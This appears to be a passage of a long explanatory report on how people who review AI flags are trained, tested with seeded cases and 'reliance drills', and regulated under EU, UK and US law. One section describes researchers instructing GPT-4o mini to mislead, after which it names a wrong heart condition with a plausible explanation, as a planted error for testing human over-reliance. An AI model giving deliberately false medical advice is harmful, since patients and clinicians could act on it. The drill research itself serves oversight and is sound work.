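In a study at a European airport, officers found 88 per cent of the fictional threats. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate how realistic 600 images of these threats were, and corrected the results because the sample included extra missed threats. The officers judged 34 per cent of the images unrealistic, either because the weapon was badly placed or because no attacker would have put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65 per cent of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic,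 compared with 8 per cent of those of bags and suitcases.

Unrealistic fictional threats are probably easier to find, so the hit rate is likely to overstate how well officers detect threats. If officers had found all of the 34 per cent that were unrealistic, they would have found about 82 per cent of the rest. The rate can still be useful for comparing officers, because those who find more fictional threats also do better in a certification test.

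One solution is to build the whole image in advance and check that it looks realistic, but this works only if officers cannot see the actual bag. Many people who review AI flags work from files and never see the customer or patient, so organisations could give them complete fictional cases.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an early evaluation, detection improved at airports that had adopted the method compared with airports that had not. Officers also said it made the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can hardly check this because the performance data are classified.

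Even the authorities that held the data did not always use them fully. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the issue in *Aviation Security* (2016). HSToday reported that airports had submitted incomplete results every year from 2009 to 2014 because software was incompatible and results were not uploaded automatically. GAO recommended that airports submit complete results, by hand if necessary, and now lists the recommendation as implemented.

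The method measures only missed threats, so an officer who reported every bag would have a perfect hit rate. To use it for AI flags, an organisation would need to seed correct flags, false flags and true cases that the classifier did not flag.

Fictional cases also cannot test everything an operator does. A fraud analyst's most useful check is often a phone call to the customer, and a fictional payment has no customer unless a colleague plays the part.

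### Can seeded cases improve detection?

Seeded cases could also make operators better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven laboratory attempts to help people miss fewer rare targets, including adding a second searcher and forcing delays. The only one that worked was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms.

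Becker and colleagues spread such targets through the task instead. In one experiment, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each appeared in a tenth of the displays. The researchers then added 50 seeded displays to 150 ordinary ones. One letter appeared in four-fifths of the seeded displays and the other in the rest. Students found the more frequently seeded letter in 78.9 per cent of the ordinary displays where it appeared, up from 70.5 per cent. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, seeding did not improve detection of a letter that never appeared in the seeded displays.

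Eye tracking suggested that students overlooked the seeded letter less often because seeding made them look first at shapes that resembled it. Seeding helped whether or not students were told how they had done, so it seems to have worked mainly by making them expect that letter more often. Students who got feedback also did better overall.

If the same holds for fraud, seeded investment scams will help analysts notice investment scams but not fake invoices. Similarly, in the Berlin control-room experiments, experience of missed alarms did not help students reject a wrong diagnosis. But letters are much simpler than payments, and analysts who think about fraud as a category might get better at noticing other kinds of fraud too.

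In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) report a less encouraging result. For the same total amount of work, either two people searched each image, or one person searched it and spent the time saved on seeded images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. When the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours, people with seeded images found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing sign that they had become better at telling targets from harmless discs. Chen and Howe therefore do not recommend a trial in clinics. The participants were not radiologists, and with only seven pairs of initial searchers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

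Both experiments used far more seeded cases than most organisations would have time to review. Seeded cases made up a quarter of the displays in the experiment with letters and about 42 per cent in the one by Chen and Howe. An analyst who reviews 30 real payments a day would have to review 10 fictional ones as well to reach a quarter. At lower rates, seeded cases are useful mainly for measurement.

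### Deliberate mistakes in the AI's output

Threat image projection alters the case that the officer judges. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes altering the AI's advice instead. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly inserts a mistake into the advice and checks whether the user rejects it, much as companies test their staff with fake scam emails.

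Investigators can edit the advice by hand or instruct a language model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues gave this instruction to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it which heart condition causes a particular sound. The model normally answered correctly, but when told to mislead, it named the wrong condition and gave a plausible explanation.

The main danger is that a planted mistake will harm someone. A fictional gun briefly delays a passenger, but false medical advice could reach a patient. In Hunter and colleagues' main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted error. The email system blocks sending during the drill, and a doctor with an urgent message can suspend drills. Afterwards, investigators check for harm and correct it. Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment where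 a mistake could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command.

Drills can also do harm, because staff who expect tricks may become anxious, reject good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend a debriefing after each drill to explain that staff should neither trust AI advice blindly nor reject all of it. Someone who fails a drill gets a warning, then a course if the problem continues. If many people fail, the organisation should change the procedure or stop using the AI.

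The drills are a proposal, and nobody has shown that they work. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. It would compare overall accuracy as well as over-reliance, so it could show whether drills make people too suspicious.

A drill alone could not reveal this, because a doctor who rejects all AI advice passes every time. Planted mistakes may also be easier or harder to spot than the AI's real mistakes. An organisation with records of these real mistakes can avoid this problem by using them in drills.

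### What 20 seeded cases can justify

If one email in a thousand contained a planted error, a doctor who sends 40 emails a day, 220 days a year, would face about nine drills a year. Collecting 20 results would take more than two years, and 20 is still a small sample.

Consider an analyst who correctly rejects 16 of 20 seeded false flags. Her estimated rate is 80 per cent. For an observed share *p* among *n* cases, a common formula for the 95 per cent interval is

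[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

This gives a range of roughly 58 to 92 per cent. Her bank can reasonably conclude that she rejects more than half of false flags like these. It can also go through the four mistakes with her. If all four involved a payee with a new account, for example, she may be giving that reason too much weight.

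The result does not justify disciplining her for missing a 90 per cent standard. About 13 per cent of analysts whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent would get 16 or fewer right by chance, which is six or seven in a team of 50 such analysts. The bank also can't conclude that she is worse than a colleague who rejected 18, or that her own performance has fallen since last year, when she rejected 18.

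Groups are easier to judge than individuals. If ten analysts together rejected 160 of 200 false flags, the interval would narrow to between 74 and 85 per cent. It could be somewhat wider, because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. That may still be enough to show that a whole team needs a refresher course.

Her 80 per cent comes from false flags alone, so it doesn't show how she treats correct ones. The bank needs to seed a similar number of correct flags as well.

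### Why the outcomes of upheld flags mislead

Real outcomes seem a better guide than seeded cases, but an organisation usually learns most about the flags its operators uphold, because someone investigates those. When an analyst dismisses a fraud flag, the payment goes through, and the organisation learns of any fraud late or not at all.

This can reward the wrong change in behaviour. For the earlier example of 585 flagged payments, 90 of them fraudulent, the table shows what might happen if analysts became stricter about which flags they uphold.

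| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags upheld | 150 | 80 |
| Frauds among them | 75 | 60 |
| Share of upheld flags that are right | 50% | 75% |
| Flags dismissed | 435 | 505 |
| Frauds among them | 15 | 30 |

The analysts now release twice as many of the frauds that the classifier caught, but a manager who sees only the first three rows will think they have improved greatly. If the bank used only those rows to choose practice cases, the lessons would contain plenty of flags that analysts wrongly upheld and none that they wrongly dismissed.

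Random audits of dismissed flags fill in the last row. A second analyst reviews the payment from the beginning, ideally without knowing what the first one decided, and contacts the customer if necessary. Before the change, about 3.4 per cent of dismissed flags were frauds, and afterwards about 5.9 per cent were. An audit of 100 dismissed flags would be expected to find three or four frauds before the change and six after it, a difference too small to be reliable. The bank would have to combine several months of audits, and could rarely use them to judge one analyst.

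The bank needs a separate audit to find frauds that the classifier never flagged. In the example, there are 10 among 9,415 unflagged payments, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. If the sample contained none, the bank could be 95 per cent confident only that the share of frauds was below about 0.3 per cent, which allows for up to 28 missed frauds. It can make better use of the auditors' time by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the total.

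Audits have to be random. Checking only the cases that already look suspicious may find more frauds per hour, but it can't reveal the kinds of fraud that nobody suspects.

### How many cases can one person handle?

A longer queue alone may lower an operator's accuracy. Kaza and colleagues measured this before comparing ways of choosing which cases to refer. In their radar task, people had two minutes to classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects by following a decision tree. Someone who followed it perfectly would identify 87 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6 per cent of the others as hostile. The software used a simpler rule that identified 81 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly labelled 18 per cent of the others.

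The measured results roughly matched a model in which people took 12 seconds per object, so they had time for only 10, and the system labelled the rest at random. Under this model, with 15 objects, only about 75 per cent of hostile objects get the right label and 20 per cent of the others get the wrong one. A person who does better than the software with 10 objects therefore does worse than the software with 15.

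Part of that decline comes from the random labels, and a system that handled unfinished cases differently would give a different result. The researchers also excluded 10 of the 28 participants for completing less than 55 per cent of their tasks. The slowest people would probably have shown a steeper decline.

The policy comparison described earlier then used valid results from 14 other people. From each batch of 30 objects, the random policy sent them 7, and the selective policy rarely sent more than 9. Both policies allowed for workload, so the selective policy's better results show the value of choosing cases well. In the researchers' simulations, a version of the selective policy with a fixed number of referrals did almost as well, so an organisation can choose cases selectively and still give its staff a steady workload.

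### What training cannot replace

The first requirement is enough time per case. An analyst with seven hours for 35 flags has 12 minutes for each, including phone calls and notes. If a proper enquiry takes 20 minutes, she can handle only 21. Training can't give her time for the other 14, and cases can go unread when an employer leaves such a gap, as happened at Bank of America. Employers should measure accuracy at several workloads and cap the number of cases below the level at which accuracy starts to fall.

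Operators also need the authority to overrule the AI, which is a legal requirement in some settings, and they need to be able to use it in practice. If rejecting a flag takes a form and a supervisor's signature while accepting it takes one click, people in a hurry will accept more flags regardless of their training. An organisation can check for this by comparing how long it takes to accept and to reject a flag, and by tracking how often supervisors refuse requests to overrule.

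Operators need a named contact for cases they cannot settle in time, and a deputy for when that person is away. The same contact should be able to investigate the software or switch it off. Hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores one at a time, but this did not repair the fault that produced them.

People who disagree with the AI for good reasons need protection when they turn out to be wrong. In the earlier example, a flagged payment still has a 4 per cent chance of being fraudulent after a reassuring phone call. An analyst who sensibly releases 100 such payments will let through about four frauds. If she is reprimanded for each fraud but faces no consequences for holding up honest payments, she will learn to uphold every flag. Managers should therefore judge her decisions by what she knew and checked at the time. For the same reason, they should be careful about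 using seeded cases to punish individuals.

Finally, operators need retraining when the model changes, even if the new version is better. The security guard in the earlier example learned to rely on her own judgment for flags from unlit areas at night, and she makes 80 errors on 300 of them. If an update cuts the classifier's errors on those flags from 200 to 30, judging them herself goes from preventing 120 errors to adding 50. A new threshold can also make training outdated by changing how often flags are right.

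A model can also become less accurate without an update, because the cases change. Sánchez notes that staff can recognise an output that plainly contradicts what they see at the bedside. But routine use of the hospital sepsis prediction model he examined did not reveal that its scores had become less accurate across patients as a whole. Audits therefore have to continue between updates.

Before an update, developers can run the old and new versions on the same past cases and find the ones where the versions disagree. These make good practice cases because operators' habits are most likely to be out of date on them. Operators should also learn what share of the new version's flags are right, and the organisation should start a new count of seeded-case results. Until operators have practised, the new version can run in the background while the old one continues to produce the flags.

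## What does the law require of operators and their employers?

The EU's AI Act will soon require many employers in Europe to train the people who oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk, and to give them the authority to overrule those systems. Data protection rules in the EU and the UK depend instead on whether a person really took part in a decision. The United States has narrower rules, such as one for federal agencies and one for health insurers in Arizona. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for operators.

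### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Confusingly, the Act calls both "operators". High-risk systems include those that help authorities decide who may receive public benefits, which probably covers a model like the one that scored Dutch childcare benefit applications. They also include AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A bank's payment classifier is probably not high-risk, because the Act's category for credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud.

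Article 14 is about how providers design a system. Its current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires them to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, or not use the system at all
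- stop the system safely.

Providers can build the necessary features into the software or tell deployers what to arrange themselves. For a flag, this could mean a list of the data the classifier used, a figure for how often its flags are right, and a reject button that is as easy to use as the accept button.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement because people can know about the bias and still give in to it, as the fact-checkers described earlier did despite repeated warnings. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the requirement is also hard to enforce, and that a rule aimed at providers doesn't adequately address the design and working context that cause the bias. A vendor can explain automation bias in its manual but can't control how many cases a hospital gives each radiologist.

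The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. The second check is less useful if both people look at the same two photographs.

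The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers, as deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not define these terms. Support could reasonably include enough time for each case, but an employer could dispute that.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A European agency that found a fault like the one in Allegheny County, where the tool received zeros in place of real data, might therefore have to stop using the tool rather than rely on its staff to correct scores one by one.

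Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months to find out which dismissed AI flags had been correct, which a hospital could not do if it deleted its logs after six months.

### What the Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

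| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 4 on AI literacy, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions on benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

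A system already on the market before the rules for its category start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The exemption covers every copy of the same model. If a vendor first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027, a private bank could apparently buy the unchanged system in 2029 without having to provide trained overseers under Article 26.

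The Commission can also limit Article 14 for regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would keep its duties even if the maker of its software had fewer.

Article 4 covers all AI systems, whatever their risk. It used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by arguing that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

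The new wording of Article 4 of the AI Act may change little in practice. Even under the old wording, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* said employers did not have to measure what their staff knew. In *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, the law firm CMS advised employers to keep records of training but noted that they did not need formal certificates. An employer could probably comply with the new Article 4 by offering a suitable course, without checking whether staff learned from it.

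### SCHUFA and the meaning of a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still demand that a human intervene. Organisations that have someone review each case often argue that Article 22 does not apply to them.

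In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's step counted, people would lose protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain its score and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

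By the same reasoning, a flag may count as the decision if operators nearly always follow it. The court gave no percentage, and operators may agree with most flags because most are correct. A caseworker who upholds 97 of every 100 flags on benefit claims may have examined each one carefully if 97 are right. Her employer could check by adding 20 false flags to her queue. If she upheld 19 of them, the employer could hardly argue that she was making the decisions.

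European and British regulators had taken a similar position before the judgment. According to the ICO, reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation, and they need the authority and competence to reject it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports that the ICO also made training central to whether a review counts in 2019. Reviewers should learn healthy scepticism, have a sense of how often the system could be wrong, and be confident that they will not get into trouble for overruling it.

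### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has since written this test into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Most of the Act's data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026).

The Act also makes solely automated decisions easier to justify. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) reports that the ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Employers can have a person genuinely consider each case or let the software decide. If the software decides, they must tell people about significant decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter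 conditions apply to sensitive information such as health data.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, says a person is meaningfully involved if they can influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the software's result without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

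In the ICO's case study, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. A manager was trained to review all the scores, but she studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a trained person issued them. The green candidates may have had a proper human decision.

Most employers the ICO spoke to believed they were using AI tools only to support human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions. Helping to design the scoring system does not count as human involvement in a decision, because it happens long before anyone applies.

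This affects how organisations divide work between software and people. In the two-threshold design described earlier, people review only the uncertain cases. An applicant whom the software rejects for a low score gets no human review, however carefully people review the uncertain cases.

These expectations are not yet final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance from 31 March, and consultation on it closed on 29 May. Final guidance was due in the summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A code of practice that courts will have to take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq.

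### Federal agencies and Arizona's health insurers

The main American rule for federal agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices, including adequate training and assessment for the people who operate the AI, human oversight, and a way for those affected to appeal. They had a year to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

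The memorandum does not bind private employers, and it is easier to replace than a statute. It replaced one that the previous administration issued in March 2024, and a later memorandum could replace it too, so agencies should confirm that it is still in effect before they rely on it.

Arizona's law on health insurance denials places an unusual duty on a named person. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), an insurer's medical director must individually review a denial before the insurer refuses a claim or advance authorisation for treatment on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect after 30 June 2026. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents it as protection against AI, but the statute does not mention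 AI. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, an earlier version would have banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds.

The final wording also covers recommendations from a nurse, a contractor or a simple checklist, but the word "solely" weakens it. A director who glances at the file and then follows the software could claim to have relied on both. The law also sets no minimum time for a review. A director who handled 300 denials in an eight-hour day without a break would have an average of 96 seconds for each. The insurer can still let software approve claims, because the law covers only denials.

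### What an inspector could check

A rule can require an employer to provide training, to have competent staff, or to make correct decisions. The table lists what each rule requires and the evidence an inspector could reasonably ask for.

| Rule | What it demands | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures that support learning, with no required result | Course materials and attendance records |
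| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that makes oversight possible | Whether an overseer can interpret, reject and stop the output |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Training delivered and competence, with authority and support | Training records, test results, software permissions and logs |
| GDPR, Article 22 | For decisions that an organisation says are not solely automated, a real human role | How often reviewers depart from the score, and why |
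| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Competence and real influence in each decision, or safeguards | Which files reviewers opened, including those with low scores |
| M-25-21 | Training delivered and an assessment of operators | The agency's records of both |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Independent medical judgment in each denial | Who reviewed it, what they read and what reasons they gave |

None of these rules requires correct outcomes. Other laws sometimes do. American regulators, for example, penalised Bank of America partly for failing to report suspicious activity. Of the rules in the table, Article 26 may come closest, because an inspector could ask an employer to demonstrate its overseers' "competence" by showing that they notice wrong outputs. The best evidence would be results from seeded cases, reported separately for right and wrong flags. The Act does not require such tests, but the Commission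 could recommend them in the guidelines on Article 26 that the European Parliament and Council have told it to issue.

Inspectors should not simply ask for more overrides. An operator could meet a quota by rejecting correct flags, and an operator whose classifier is very accurate might have few good reasons to overrule it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which research suggests most people do badly. In his view, oversight therefore fails to protect the public, while officials can use it to defend a flawed system by saying that a human makes the final decision. He argued that oversight also shifts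 attention from the agency that chose the system to the employee who uses it.

Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach for the AI Act. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also worries that people treat a human reviewer as a panacea.

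The evidence supports much of Green's argument. Even trained people accept wrong outputs, and an employer can document a course far more easily than a change in what its operators do. But his claim about ability is too general. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had information that the tool lacked, and they corrected many wrong scores. His demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an agency whose staff have such information should be able to show through testing that they correct errors.

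Approval in advance can stop an agency from adopting a model that treats foreign nationality as a sign of error, but it cannot find the redundancy letter in one claimant's file or a fault that starts feeding zeros into the tool a year later.

### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares operators to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

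One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Accounts that focus on their error leave out the light's designers.

Records that protect an employer in an inspection can also make it easier to blame the operator who reviews flags. Suppose an analyst with too little time for each case releases a payment that turns out to be fraudulent. Her employer can produce a certificate from her training course and a log with her name on it. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act place duties on providers and deployers, but neither article stops an employer from disciplining her. A fair investigation would also record how much time she had, what the screen displayed and whether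 she could have held the payment.

### The case for keeping a trained person

Removing the person would leave the classifier's mistakes uncorrected. In the earlier example, a bank that automatically refused every flagged payment would block 495 legitimate payments. If analysts phoned each customer first, the bank would block only about 50, but 18 fraudulent payments would go through. Many banks would accept that tradeoff, and so would most honest customers.

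This benefit depends on independent evidence, such as the phone call, and on the analyst's authority to release the payment. If either is missing, the bank pays for a reviewer but gets almost none of the benefit. Giving the analyst real authority also addresses part of Elish's concern, because it is fairer to hold people responsible for decisions they could have changed.

A person can also hear an objection that the system's designers did not foresee, and can explain the decision to the claimant, but only after reading the file. If an employer cannot give its reviewers the time or authority to do this, it would be more honest to call the decision automated and, where the law allows automated decisions, to offer people the safeguards that go with them.
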